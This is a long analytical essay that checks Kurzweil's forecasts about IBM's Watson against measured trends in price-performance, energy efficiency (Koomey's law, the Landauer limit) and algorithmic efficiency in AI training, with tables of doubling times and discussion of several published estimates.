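Chess is an awkward precedent for a forecast based on hardware. Deep Blue was a supercomputer with 30 processors and 480 chips that IBM had designed for chess alone. A doubling every 18 months gives a tenfold improvement in five years, which seems far too little to fit such a machine into eight personal computers. *The Economist* credits "vast improvements" in the software that decides which moves are worth examining. Deep Fritz needed less computing because it spent less time on bad moves. The chess case shows how quickly ordinary machines can match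 a supercomputer when programmers also find a better method, but it doesn't isolate the effect of cheaper chips.

### From 90 servers to one

Going from 90 servers to one takes 6.5 doublings. Seven years would allow 13 months for each, so Kurzweil allowed slightly more time than needed if the doubling time really was under a year. His 2005 formula gives a similar answer, with a curve that rises 90-fold between February 2011 and the summer of 2017.

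The table applies other measured doubling times to the same 6.5 doublings.

| Doubling time in years | Where the rate comes from | Wait in years | One server does the work of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Kurzweil's letter, roughly | 6.5 | 2017 |
| 1.7 | Epoch AI, AI chips sold in 2023–2025 | 11 | 2022 |
| 2.5 | Epoch AI, GPUs in general | 16 | 2027 |
| 3.0 | AI Impacts, fastest estimate | 19 | 2030 |
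| 3.4 | Coyle and Hampton, CPUs in 2005–2015 | 22 | 2033 |
| 4.8 | AI Impacts, slowest estimate | 31 | 2042 |

Watson ran on CPUs, so Coyle and Hampton's rate best fits someone who wanted to run the same program on the same kind of machine. At that rate, a server bought in 2018 for the original price would have done the work of about four of Watson's servers. The faster GPU rates apply only if programmers can rewrite the software for a GPU.

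"One server" is also a useful measure only if the server's price is fixed. In 2011 IBM already sold a larger machine, the Power 795, with up to 256 cores, so 12 of them could have supplied all of Watson's cores. Replacing Watson's 90 servers with those 12 would not have been progress, because each of the larger machines cost far more.

Watson's price also shows how much a forecast depends on its starting point. At $3.1 million for 80 trillion operations per second, $1,000 bought about 26 billion operations per second. Kurzweil's formula gives 2.2 trillion for 2011, or 85 times as much. By that formula, Watson's computing power should have cost about $36,000 in 2011, close to the price of one of its servers. Kurzweil avoided this result because he took only the rate of improvement from his trend and applied it to IBM's actual machine. Part of the gap exists because his curve follows the cheapest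 computation on the market, while IBM's price included large amounts of memory and the reliability that businesses expect from a server.

### From one server to a personal computer

Kurzweil allows only three more years to get from a server to a personal computer. At one doubling a year, that covers an eightfold difference. An eighth of $34,500 is about $4,300, so if both machines delivered the same computing power per dollar, he must have had an expensive personal computer in mind.

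Estimates from the time support that reading. In its comparison with laptops, SiliconANGLE also reckoned that one of Watson's servers was about 12 times as fast as a high-end home computer. The whole system would then equal 1,080 such computers. Matching it would take one of them 10.1 doublings, which at one a year is almost exactly Kurzweil's ten years. Ordinary machines would take longer, since ArnoldIT's *Watson in Your Hip Pocket* (2012) quotes a news report that Watson had the processing power of 6,000 desktop computers. That requires 12.6 doublings, which moves the date from 2021 to the autumn of 2023.

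These estimates count only processing speed. By Dow's figures, a well-equipped desktop of 2011 had eight gigabytes of memory, and Watson had about 2,000 times as much. Closing that gap takes 11 doublings, and memory has grown more slowly than processing speed. Ordinary personal computers today have only tens of gigabytes. Faster storage would help, because Watson used memory largely to avoid slow disks, but the original program would still be poorly suited to a home computer.

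By raw speed, on the other hand, Kurzweil missed by less than two years. The RTX 4090 graphics card, which went on sale in October 2022, slightly exceeds Watson's 80 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers. This comparison favors the card, because IBM's rating probably refers to 64-bit numbers, which such cards handle far more slowly. Much of the gain also comes from switching from an expensive business server to a gaming product.

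GPUs also did little to speed up the kind of work Watson did. Fortune (2015) reported that when IBM added Nvidia's K80 GPUs to Watson in 2015, the system answered questions only 1.7 times as fast as before, although some other tasks, including training, sped up much more.

### Smaller Watsons after 2011

Anyone could have run a small Watson in 2011 by accepting slower or worse answers. Two days after the last broadcast, IBM (2011) published instructions for building a scaled-down version at home on three machines. A single server from the original Watson had 32 cores. With enough memory, it would have taken about four minutes, by simple division, to answer a question that took two hours on a single processor. Dow told customers that most organisations did not need an answer in three seconds and could manage with fewer servers. The forecast is therefore only interesting if the small machine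 is as fast and accurate as the large one.

IBM soon announced a system that it said was smaller and faster. In the autumn of 2013 Manoj Saxena, who ran the Watson business, told a conference that Watson had shrunk from the size of a master bedroom to a single Power 750 server. *Watson's Prodigy Leads Power Systems Into The Cognitive Era* (Burger, 2013) reports that Saxena also expected this system to serve tens of thousands of users. This was less than three years after the match, and Kurzweil's schedule still had more than four years to run.

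Chips cannot have improved that fast. Their performance would have had to double every five months to cut 90 servers to one in 33 months, and the new Watson ran on the same model of server as the old one, perhaps with newer processors. IBM's next generation of chips, Power8, more than doubled the speed at which the processor could read from memory, according to Computerworld. A gain of that size is typical for one generation. Even if hardware performance had doubled by the time Saxena spoke, a factor of 45 would remain unexplained.

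Better software must explain some of this. IT Business Edge's *Putting IBM's Jeopardy Winner to Work* describes how a major overhaul by IBM's software group reduced a room of equipment to something the size of a refrigerator's vegetable drawer. An easier or at least different job may explain the rest. Saxena said that the original was a question-and-answer system and that IBM now had "a conversation system", which it tuned separately for industries such as finance and health care. A program that answers questions about one bank's products needs much less text than one that has to answer questions about ballet, postal codes and the Bible.

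The published figures are too inconsistent to divide the credit. In January 2014 IBM claimed that Watson was 24 times as fast and 90% smaller, in an announcement reproduced in CIMdata's *IBM Forms New Watson Group to Meet Growing Demand for Cognitive Innovations* (2014). eWeek's *IBM Launches $1B Watson Business Unit*, reporting the same launch, gives a 240% improvement in performance and a 75% reduction in size. If speed and size describe the same machine, IBM's figures imply about 240 times as much work from each unit of space, while eWeek's imply about 14 times. IBM also said the system had shrunk to "three stacked pizza boxes", which is much more than a 90% reduction from ten racks. Both sets of figures exceed the sevenfold gain that doubling every year would have produced in that time.

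Neither Saxena nor the announcement gives a score on *Jeopardy!* clues, so the claim that a single server matched the original Watson depends on IBM's word, and IBM was trying to sell the product at the time.

### A different program on a personal computer

IBM's staff made forecasts like Kurzweil's. Bernie Meyerson of IBM told reporters in 2012 that the power Watson needed was "dropping down like a stone", and the Daily Herald reported that he described a future "Watson 2.0" for phones and tablets. The Hindu's *IBM predicts consumers will carry a Watson in the pocket* reports that IBM executives also predicted handheld devices would have Watson's power within a decade.

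The programs that reached personal computers were language models, which work differently from Watson. A language model learns from a vast amount of text during training and then produces an answer directly from its parameters, whereas Watson searched a library, collected candidate answers and ran 50 scorers over them. A language model can therefore answer trivia questions in a few gigabytes of memory, with no stored documents.

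Trivia tests for language models usually don't allow a model to pass, so a fair comparison needs Watson's accuracy when it had to answer every question. In 2010, Ferrucci and colleagues reported that DeepQA, the software behind Watson, scored 67% on a separate set of factual questions. They describe that as close to its accuracy on unseen *Jeopardy!* clues, so Watson's accuracy across all clues was probably around 70%.

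In 2023 Mistral AI released Mistral 7B, a model with about seven billion parameters that runs on a good laptop. The company reported that the model correctly answered about 70% of the questions in TriviaQA, a test drawn from quiz websites, without looking anything up. TriviaQA questions are more direct than *Jeopardy!* clues and have fewer puns and riddles, and the test has no buzzer or penalty. Watson had also improved by the time of the match, so the two scores are only roughly comparable. Still, they suggest that a laptop reached something like Watson's level by late 2023. Smaller programs that look up passages in a stored encyclopedia may have done so earlier.

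### How the forecast fared

On size, Kurzweil was right that the ability to answer general-knowledge questions would move from a room of servers to a machine one person could own. If the forecast was about Watson itself, it was wrong. By 2018 IBM had a different product to sell and no reason to put the 2011 program on a single server.

Kurzweil's dates hold up reasonably well for when smaller computers would match Watson's ability, but poorly for when they could run the original program. IBM claimed to have Watson running on a single server more than four years before his date, and a laptop program of roughly comparable accuracy arrived within three years of his date for a personal computer. At the rate Coyle and Hampton measured for CPUs between 2005 and 2015, Watson's original program would not run on one server of the original price until the 2030s. His forecast for search engines cannot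 be scored because he did not say what would count as processing language in Watson's way.

The weakest part of Kurzweil's forecast is his reasoning. He calculated the wait from the price of computing alone, but most of the early reduction in Watson's size came from changes in the software and the task, and the program that later ran on laptops used an entirely different method. Those changes happened to make up for hardware that improved more slowly than he expected. A forecaster who used his method for a task where no better algorithm could be found would have got the date wrong by a decade or more.

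A defender of the law could answer that software is also information technology, and that cheaper computing helps people write better programs. Watson's history gives this some support. Ferrucci's team ran more than 5,500 experiments in three years, averaging about 2,000 hours of processor time each, and believed they could not have done so without a large parallel machine. Over roughly the last two of those years, Watson's error rate when it attempted 70% of clues fell from about 30% to 15% of attempted answers. But if better hardware and better software both count, a forecaster needs a doubling time that includes both, and Kurzweil's figure for computing per dollar does not.

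### Cloud access and the market

Kurzweil correctly predicted that people would get access to Watson through the cloud sooner than on their own machines. IBM announced in November 2013 that software companies could build on Watson over the internet. This prediction did not depend on efficiency doubling, because many users can share one machine. At three seconds a question, the original Watson could have answered 28,800 questions a day. Its servers cost $3.1 million, which over four years of constant use comes to about seven cents a question, excluding electricity and staff.

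Lower computing costs did not make Watson a successful business. By October 2015, IBM had offered Watson in the cloud for almost two years and had cut its hardware to a small fraction of the original. Yet Fortune (2015) reported that the company was still working on ways to make money from it, even as it announced another $1 billion for a consulting group to speed up sales. Server costs were evidently no longer the obstacle. A hospital or bank also had to supply suitable documents, adapt the system to its own vocabulary and decide how far to trust the answers, none of which could be done by using faster chips.

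IBM gives a more favourable account, saying that roughly 70% of the world's financial institutions use Watson. But TechTarget's *IBM Watson supercomputer* describes today's Watson as a suite of business products, so a bank that uses one of them may not be using any of the technology that won on *Jeopardy!*. The article attributes Watson's failure to meet expectations partly to IBM's missteps.

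## Watson's electricity use compared with the brain's

Watson used several thousand times as much electricity as either opponent's brain. A forecaster can turn that ratio into a date by counting doublings, as with the 90 servers. The relevant doubling time is that of energy efficiency, measured in calculations per joule, which has improved at a different pace from price-performance.

### Estimates of the two power figures

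The most authoritative figure comes from John Kelly, who directed IBM Research. In *Will IBM’s Watson Usher in a New Era of Cognitive Computing?*, a Scientific American interview from about two years after the match, he says that Watson used 85,000 watts (85 kW) and that a human brain uses about 20. KQED's *IBM's Watson Computer and the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on a talk by David Ferrucci, gives about 80 kW, plus 20 tons of cooling capacity. Twenty tons of cooling can remove about 70 kW of heat, roughly what such a machine gives off.

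The technology writer Om Malik reports a much higher figure for Watson, 200 kW, from Kaushik Roy of Purdue University. Roy also put the chess computer Deep Blue at 15 kW and the Go program AlphaGo at 300 kW. Each of Watson's servers could give off at most about 2 kW of heat, or about 175 kW for all 90, so Roy's figure may reflect maximum ratings or include cooling. Twenty tons of air conditioning could not have removed a steady 200 kW of heat.

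The Dish's *Humans Beat Watson… On Energy Use?* (2011) quotes the writer Jonah Lehrer, who could find no reliable figure for Watson but estimated that it used "many tens of thousands of times" the energy of all the brains on stage. He assumed a brain uses 12 W. At that rate, Watson's 85 kW is about 3,500 times the power used by the two contestants' brains alone, so he overstated the gap by a factor of about ten.

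Estimates of the brain's power use vary by a factor of two, from 12 W to 24 W. *Power of the brain*, a 2015 blog post, starts from a diet of 2,500 kilocalories a day, or about 120 W, and assigns a fifth of it, 24 W, to the brain. If Watson used 80 kW and the brain uses 24 W, the ratio of Watson's power use to the brain's is 3,300. With 200 kW for Watson and 12 W for the brain, it is 16,700. One could also argue for counting the whole body's 120 W, since a brain can't answer questions without a body. That reduces the ratio for an 85 kW Watson to about 700.

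Energy per answer is a fairer measure than power, because a slow machine can draw little power and still use a lot of energy. Khalifa University gives about 114 watt-hours for Watson and one-sixtieth of a watt-hour for a person, which is the energy a 20 W brain uses in three seconds. At 85 kW, Watson would use 71 watt-hours in that time, so the university must have assumed a higher power or a longer answer.

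### Pearson's "80% human"

Tony Pearson, a senior consultant at IBM, compared Watson more favorably with the brain, calling it "80% human," according to the German trade paper Computerwoche. He cited Kurzweil's estimates that a brain holds about 1.25 terabytes of data and performs at roughly 100 teraflops, or 100 trillion floating-point operations per second. Watson had 80 teraflops and used about one terabyte for its stored text.

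The result depends on which estimate of the brain's computing speed one uses. A hundred teraflops is 10¹⁴ operations per second, a hundredth of the 10¹⁶ that Kurzweil uses for his dates. With the larger number, Watson would be 0.8% human. Route Fifty's *IBM's Watson vs. the human brain* (2011) cites estimates of 100 petaflops, or 10¹⁷, which would make it 0.08%. IFLScience's *The human brain runs on 20 watts of power* quotes Advait Madhavan of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, who in 2023 put the brain at an exaflop, or 10¹⁸, which would make Watson less than 0.01% human.

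The memory comparison is no more reliable. According to Route Fifty, estimates for the brain range from 750 gigabytes to 6.4 terabytes, and it is doubtful that anyone can determine the true value. Pearson also counted only Watson's text. If he had counted all 15 terabytes of its memory, he would have found Watson equivalent to 12 humans.

Even with an agreed estimate, the percentage would compare unlike things. Watson's 80 teraflops measure how much arithmetic its processors can do at full speed. Because a brain does no floating-point arithmetic, the figures for it are guesses at how much a computer would need to do to imitate its neurons and synapses. If the measure were sums actually completed, a person who takes seven seconds to add two numbers would be trillions of times slower than Watson. Much of the brain's activity also goes into seeing, moving and regulating the body, while Watson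 could only play a quiz. The power ratio of 4,250 has the advantage of comparing Watson and a brain doing the same job.

### Koomey's law and its slowdown

*Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard et al., 2011) measured how fast computers had become more energy-efficient. Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher then at Stanford, and his colleagues took speeds mostly from Nordhaus's study of computer prices and added measurements of the power each machine drew at full load. They divided the calculations each machine did in an hour by the kilowatt-hours it used, starting with ENIAC, the vacuum-tube computer that the US Army unveiled in 1946.

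Calculations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009, a trend known as Koomey's law. The efficiency of vacuum-tube computers doubled every 1.35 years up to 1958. Efficiency rose even faster during the switch to transistors, when the best machines on sale around 1960 were about 100 times as efficient as the worst. Progress then slowed, and the efficiency of personal computers doubled every 1.52 years from 1975 onwards.

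Koomey and colleagues attribute the trend to how engineers made computers faster. A smaller transistor moves fewer electrons over a shorter distance, so it switches faster and uses less energy each time. Smaller vacuum tubes had a similar advantage. As designers packed more transistors together, they also had to cut the power of each one to keep the chip from overheating.

That mechanism weakened around 2000. Until then, engineers could lower the voltage as they shrank transistors, a pattern called Dennard scaling, so a chip with more transistors needed no more power. But below a certain voltage, transistors leak current even when off. Koomey re-examined the 2011 data and reports in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* that efficiency at full load doubled only every 2.6 years after 2000. *Our article, “Efficiency's brief reprieve”* (Koomey 2015) gives 2.7 years for the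 same period. New data for 2008 to 2016 from the chipmaker AMD, where Koomey's co-author Sam Naffziger worked, matched the slower trend almost exactly.

Koomey and Naffziger's *Energy Efficiency of Computing* (Electronic Design, 2016) gives a 100-fold efficiency gain over a decade at the old pace and a 16-fold gain at the new one. In the original paper, the old pace was expected to continue. In slides from the year before, Koomey (2010) reports that his line accounted for 98.3% of the variation in the data on a logarithmic scale. As with Kurzweil's price-performance curve, a close fit over so many powers of ten can hide a change of slope in the last nine years.

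Koomey and Naffziger found that what they call typical-use efficiency doubled faster, about every 1.5 years. Most computers run at full speed only 1% or 2% of the time, and manufacturers had greatly reduced the power computers use when idle. That reduction saves electricity on a laptop but not when Watson answers a question, because Watson runs at full load while it answers.

### When Watson's program would run on 20 watts

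Dividing 85,000 by 20 gives 4,250, which takes 12 doublings. Starting from February 2011, the date depends on the doubling time as follows.

| Doubling time in years | Where the rate comes from | Wait in years | Watson's program runs on 20 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Kurzweil's rate for price-performance | 12 | 2023 |
| 1.57 | Koomey and colleagues, 1946–2009 | 19 | 2030 |
| 2.6 | Koomey, after 2000 | 31 | 2042 |
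| 3.0 | Epoch AI, machine-learning GPUs in 2010–2023 | 36 | 2047 |

The rate in the first row comes from computing per dollar, and none of the measurements of energy efficiency supports it. *Power of the brain* (2015) used Koomey's original rate and concluded that Watson could match the brain's energy use "by the 2030s", but the slowdown had already begun by 2015. Watson's program would need about 85 W by October 2026 if efficiency doubled every 1.57 years, and about 1,300 W if it doubled every 2.6 years.

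The uncertainty about power matters much less. Taking the highest figure for Watson and the lowest for the brain adds two doublings, or about five years at the slower rate.

Every row also assumes that the program stays the same and only the chips improve. IBM had already improved the software by the time Kelly gave his interview. He told Scientific American that Watson was about three times as fast and a quarter the size, partly because of better hardware but with "a lot of it" coming from more efficient algorithms. If Watson's power use fell in proportion to its size, each answer took about a twelfth of the energy it had before. Two years of better chips would account for a factor of 1.7 to 2.4, leaving a factor of five to seven for the software. This estimate is rough because Kelly gave no new power figure.

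Chess is a clearer case. According to the programmer Jacques Mattheij, Pocket Fritz matched Deep Blue's strength on a mobile phone in 2009 while examining only a small fraction of the positions. Koomey's original rate would have cut Deep Blue's 15 kW to about 75 W in the 12 years between the two. A phone of the time used a watt or two, so most of the remaining saving must have come from a better program.

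### What high power use shows about a method

In 2011, programmers and researchers argued about whether Watson's electricity use counted against it as AI. Critics thought it did, because IBM had taken fairly simple statistical methods and added machines until the answers came fast enough, and nobody had learned much about language from that. They would have been more impressed by a quiz machine that used no more power than a person and had comparable memory and speed. They reasoned that a team working under that limit would have to find a compact way to represent language, just as the brain had to evolve one, and they doubted that anyone could reach the brain's efficiency by optimising Watson's approach.

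The critics supported this with an argument from the theory of computation. The number of possible five-minute conversations is finite, so in principle a program could hold a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Nobody would call the table intelligent, so good answers alone don't prove intelligence. One also has to know what resources the machine used to produce them. The critics thought a machine that used thousands of times a person's resources and gave no better answers was probably closer to the table.

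Watson's defenders replied that power mixes two different things:

power = energy per operation × operations per second

The first factor depends on the hardware and improves smoothly, while the second depends on the program, which may not improve for years and then improve all at once. Defenders argued that if IBM moved the same program to a chip that used a thousandth of the energy, the critics would have to call it a success, even though its method hadn't changed. The critics answered that real chips can't become that much more efficient without computing in a different way. Defenders also noted that Watson's program used few operations, about a thousandth as many per second as a brain by the 100-petaflop estimate.

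The other defence was that engineers usually get something working before they make it efficient, and a team required to solve language understanding within 150 W might not have solved it at all. One critic agreed that prototypes may waste resources but thought Watson's method was so unlike an efficient one that IBM would learn little by refining it.

The defenders were right that Koomey's law describes only the energy per operation, so it cannot predict when a machine will reach a given power use if its program is going to change. The critics made the better prediction about Watson itself, because the programs that later answered trivia on a laptop were language models, which use a different method from Watson's. A laptop under heavy load draws perhaps 50 to 100 W, a few times as much as a brain. Programs with roughly Watson's ability therefore came close to the brain's power use in late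 2023, about when efficiency doubling every year would have predicted, even though chips had improved much more slowly. As the defenders had expected, developers built very large and wasteful language models before they made small ones that worked well.

### Measurements of recent AI systems

Chips for AI have stayed near the slower trend. In its study of machine-learning hardware, Epoch AI finds that 32-bit calculations per joule doubled every 3.0 years from 2010 to 2023, with a range of 2.7 to 3.3. Switching to 8-bit numbers on special circuits made chips about 13 times as fast on average, but designers cannot repeat that gain many times because few bits remain to remove.

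Newer chips have improved in efficiency at a similar pace. By Nvidia's specifications, the H100 of 2022 does 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second on 700 W, and the B200, which followed about two years later, does 2,250 trillion on 1,000 W. The B200 therefore does 1.6 times as many operations per joule, which again means a doubling about every three years.

Energy per answer has fallen much faster. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), Google reports that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. The AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours, ordinary processors and memory 0.06, idle spare machines 0.02, and data-centre overheads such as cooling 0.02. A narrower method of counting gives 0.10 watt-hours. Neither figure includes the energy used to train the model.

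Google also says that the median electricity use per prompt fell 33-fold in a year. Better chips would account for a factor of about 1.3, so nearly all of the change must have come from smaller or better-designed models, fuller use of each machine and perhaps a different mix of prompts. The median is also a poor guide to long tasks, which can use far more electricity than a typical question.

Energy use fell 300-fold in 14 years, from Watson's 71 watt-hours to 0.24 for a Gemini prompt, so efficiency doubled every 1.7 years on average. That rate resembles Koomey's original law, but the average would have been useless for predicting any particular year, because five of the eight doublings came in the final one. The comparison is also loose, because a Gemini prompt may ask for a page of writing, and Google's figure includes cooling while Watson's does not.

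A 20 W brain takes 43 seconds to use 0.24 watt-hours, the energy used by the median prompt. The date when computers match the brain's efficiency therefore depends on the task. The brain is still about 14 times as efficient for a quiz clue that a contestant answers in three seconds, but the computer uses less energy for a request that would take a person ten minutes.

*Intelligence per Watt* (2025), by researchers at Stanford University and Together AI, reports tests of more than 20 models small enough for a laptop. The researchers ran them on eight kinds of chip, using a million real questions that each needed a single reply. Judged against the best large models, the small ones answered 88.7% of the questions successfully, though the share varied by subject. When the researchers divided accuracy by power drawn, data-centre chips scored at least 1.4 times as high as laptop chips running the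 same model. Running a model on a personal device therefore does not in itself save electricity.

The best ratio of accuracy to power improved 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025. If chips followed the trends above, they contributed a factor of about 1.6 or 1.7, which leaves roughly a threefold gain from better models. A weakness of this measure is that it uses power instead of energy, so a chip that draws half the power but takes twice as long gets double the score for the same electricity.

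Total electricity use equals energy per calculation times the number of calculations, so it rises whenever the number of calculations grows faster than efficiency. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity, and expects them to use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030.

### The Landauer limit

Physics sets a floor under the energy that ordinary computing needs. When a computer erases a bit, two possible states become one, and the lost disorder has to leave the machine as heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that the minimum heat is

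E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, E is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

The most efficient chip in Epoch AI's data, Nvidia's L40, does about 300 billion 32-bit operations per joule, so each operation takes 3.3 × 10⁻¹² joules. That is about 1.1 billion times the limit for erasing one bit. But a single operation erases many bits inside the chip. If it erases 1,000, which is only a plausible round number, the chip uses about a million times the minimum energy, a gap of 20 doublings.

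Koomey and colleagues cite an older estimate of a similar size. In 1985 the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that computers that use electrons for switching could become 10¹¹ times as efficient. By 2009 engineers had improved efficiency by a factor of 40,000, leaving room for a further factor of 2.5 million.

At the measured pace of one doubling every three years, starting from the L40's release in 2022, chips would reach the limit in the early 2080s. At Kurzweil's pace of one doubling a year, they would reach it in about 2042. Designers could in principle go beyond the limit with reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, but nobody has built a practical general-purpose machine that way.

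The limit does not prevent Watson's program from running on the power of a brain. Under the same assumption that each operation erases 1,000 bits, 80 trillion operations per second need at least a quarter of a milliwatt, about one eighty-thousandth of what a brain uses.

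## The computing needed to train a model to a given level

Better programs did more than better chips to shrink Watson and to cut the electricity used for each Gemini answer. Researchers have studied gains from better programs most closely in the training of AI models. Training takes a countable number of floating-point operations (FLOP), so researchers can compare how many FLOP developers needed in each year to reach the same score. Estimates range from a doubling of efficiency every 18 months to one every two months. They differ partly because of noise and partly because the researchers measured different things.

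### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

In the simplest method, a researcher picks a score on some test and finds the model that reached it with the least training computation in each year. Plotted on a logarithmic scale against the date, these minimums should fall roughly along a line, and the slope of the line is the rate of progress. If the computation needed falls by a factor g each year, efficiency doubles every

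12 × ln 2 / ln g months.

A factor of 3, or "3x a year", therefore means a doubling every 7.6 months.

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI made the best-known early measurement in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They measured how much computation it took to train a network to the accuracy of AlexNet, which won an image-recognition contest in 2012. By 2019, it took 44 times less computation, which they describe as efficiency doubling about every 16 months. Chips that doubled in performance every two years would have improved only 11-fold over the same seven years.

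Kurzweil's latest doubling time for computing per dollar is also sixteen months. If both trends held, the cost of training a network to AlexNet's level would halve every eight months.

Later work on image recognition found faster progress. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses an estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2022) that the computation needed fell by a factor of 2.5 a year (0.4 orders of magnitude), halving every nine months. Their 80% interval for the halving time runs from about five to 15 months, so the earlier figure lies just outside it.

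### Estimates for language models

Developers usually score a language model in training by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token of a text. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, used data on hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 to fit an equation in which performance depends on a model's parameters, training data and date. The effect of the date shows how much better a later model does with the same resources. They found that efficiency doubled about every eight months, or grew roughly 3x a year, for a total gain of about 22,000x.

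The rate at which training efficiency improves is very uncertain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho gives a 95% interval of 1.5x to 64x a year, recalculated on updated data. This means efficiency could double every two months or every 20, so ten doublings would take between 20 months and 17 years.

Parker Whitfill, another researcher, raised a problem that more data of the same kind would not fix. The equation assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. If the laboratories with the most computation also have the best methods, researchers using the equation can mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other. Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and accepts that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

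Loss is also an indirect measure of what a model can do. Tests of ability are more direct, but a test stops being informative once every new model gets nearly full marks, often within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. They fitted the equation

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%.

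They then related capability to training computation F:

C = k log F + b

Here k is the capability a developer gains from extra computation alone, and b is the quality of the methods. Ho and colleagues estimated k by comparing models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama series, because models in a generation share one training recipe. The average estimate was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

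This figure depends heavily on 12 Llama models, four from each of three generations. Using only the Llama 2 models gives 4x a year, while using only the Llama 3.1 models gives 20x. The Llama 3.1 models gained less from extra computation, so more of the overall progress is attributed to better methods. Ho and colleagues could not find a reason for the difference and kept all three generations. Their full range is 1x to 50x a year, so the data are compatible with both no progress and a doubling every two months.

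### Catch-up progress

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training computation with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. For each of 12 score levels, he fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less computation than any earlier model. On the median line, the computation required falls by 16x a year. An average that gives more weight to levels with more of these models is about 60x.

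The individual lines range from 2x a year to 30,000x a year. A line looks steeper when early models used more computation than they needed to reach a score. In February 2025, for example, xAI's Grok 3 became the first model in the data to score 45. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet also passed that level, with much less computation by Epoch AI's estimate. Scher acknowledges that training did not become ten times as efficient in that week. The line for this score remains very steep even without Grok 3.

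Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who also worked on the Rosetta Stone paper, at first attributed the whole result to Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers had reportedly used extra computation to make up for weaker methods. Scher removed both models, and the median stayed at 16x while the weighted average fell to 44x. Shah withdrew that claim but still considered the estimate too high, because developers increasingly tune models to popular tests and some test questions leak into training data. Newer models also reason at length before they answer, which reduces the computation needed for training but increases the computation needed for every answer. But he agreed that 3x was too low for this kind of progress.

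Scher and Shah also made forecasts, starting from a DeepSeek model of September 2025 that scored about 65 on the index after an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Scher predicted that a year later someone would reach 65 with a twentieth of that computation, and Shah predicted about a thirteenth. Both forecasts were close to the 16x median and well below the 60x in the title. They can be checked only if the index keeps the same tests, and Scher expected its contents to change.

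| Estimate | What it measures | Fall in computation per year | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition at AlexNet's level, 2012–2019 | 1.7x | 16 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition in general | 2.5x | 9 |
| Ho and Besiroglu's team | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 3x | 7.6 |
| Ho and colleagues | Test scores of leading language models | 6x | 4.6 |
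| Scher, median | Repeating an earlier model's test score, 2023–2025 | 16x | 3 |
| Scher, weighted average | Repeating an earlier model's test score, 2023–2025 | 60x | 2 |

Scher's figures measure catch-up progress, which is how quickly the computation needed to repeat an existing achievement falls. Unlike the developer who got there first, a later developer knows that the goal is reachable and can train its model on the leading model's answers, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from and took 3% of the computation. The later developer's total leaves out the computation that went into the original model, so part of the apparent saving is work that someone else has already done.

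Distillation does much less for a laboratory trying to build the most capable model yet, since it has no better model to copy. Ho and colleagues therefore exclude models they know to be distilled. Their 6x figure is a better guide than Scher's 16x to how much further the leaders could get on a fixed budget, while Scher's is better for estimating how soon a smaller competitor could match today's leaders. The 3x figure from Ho and Besiroglu's team covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later stages in which developers teach it to follow instructions and reason.

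### Retraining models with older methods

None of these estimates identifies the inventions behind the gains. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for them by experiment. They started with a small modern Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, replaced parts of it with older versions, retrained it, and compared how much computation each model needed to reach the same loss.

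The parts of the model that the researchers varied included the function each artificial neuron applies to its input, the way the model represents word order, and the rescaling that keeps numbers inside the network within a workable range. They also varied the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and the schedule on which those adjustments shrink. Most of these changes reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of 2.

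They also compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the leading design before 2017. An LSTM reads a text in order and carries forward a running summary, while a Transformer can look back directly at any earlier word in its input. Multiplying all the separately measured gains, including this one, gives 21.7x, but making all the changes together gave only 7.9x. Improvements overlap, so a forecaster who multiplies the gains from separate papers will overestimate progress.

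Gundlach and colleagues then included estimates from other work for three improvements they had not tested. Better data might contribute 3x and better ways of splitting text into tokens 1.6x. They allowed another 2x for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. The combined gain was 76x, about 290 times too small to explain the 22,000x that Ho and Besiroglu's team had found.

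Most of the missing gain appeared when they varied the amount of computation. They trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs over a similar range, and fitted each family to the equation

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where C is now the training computation and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. A Transformer with the older components had an exponent of 0.089, so the later refinements hardly changed the slope.

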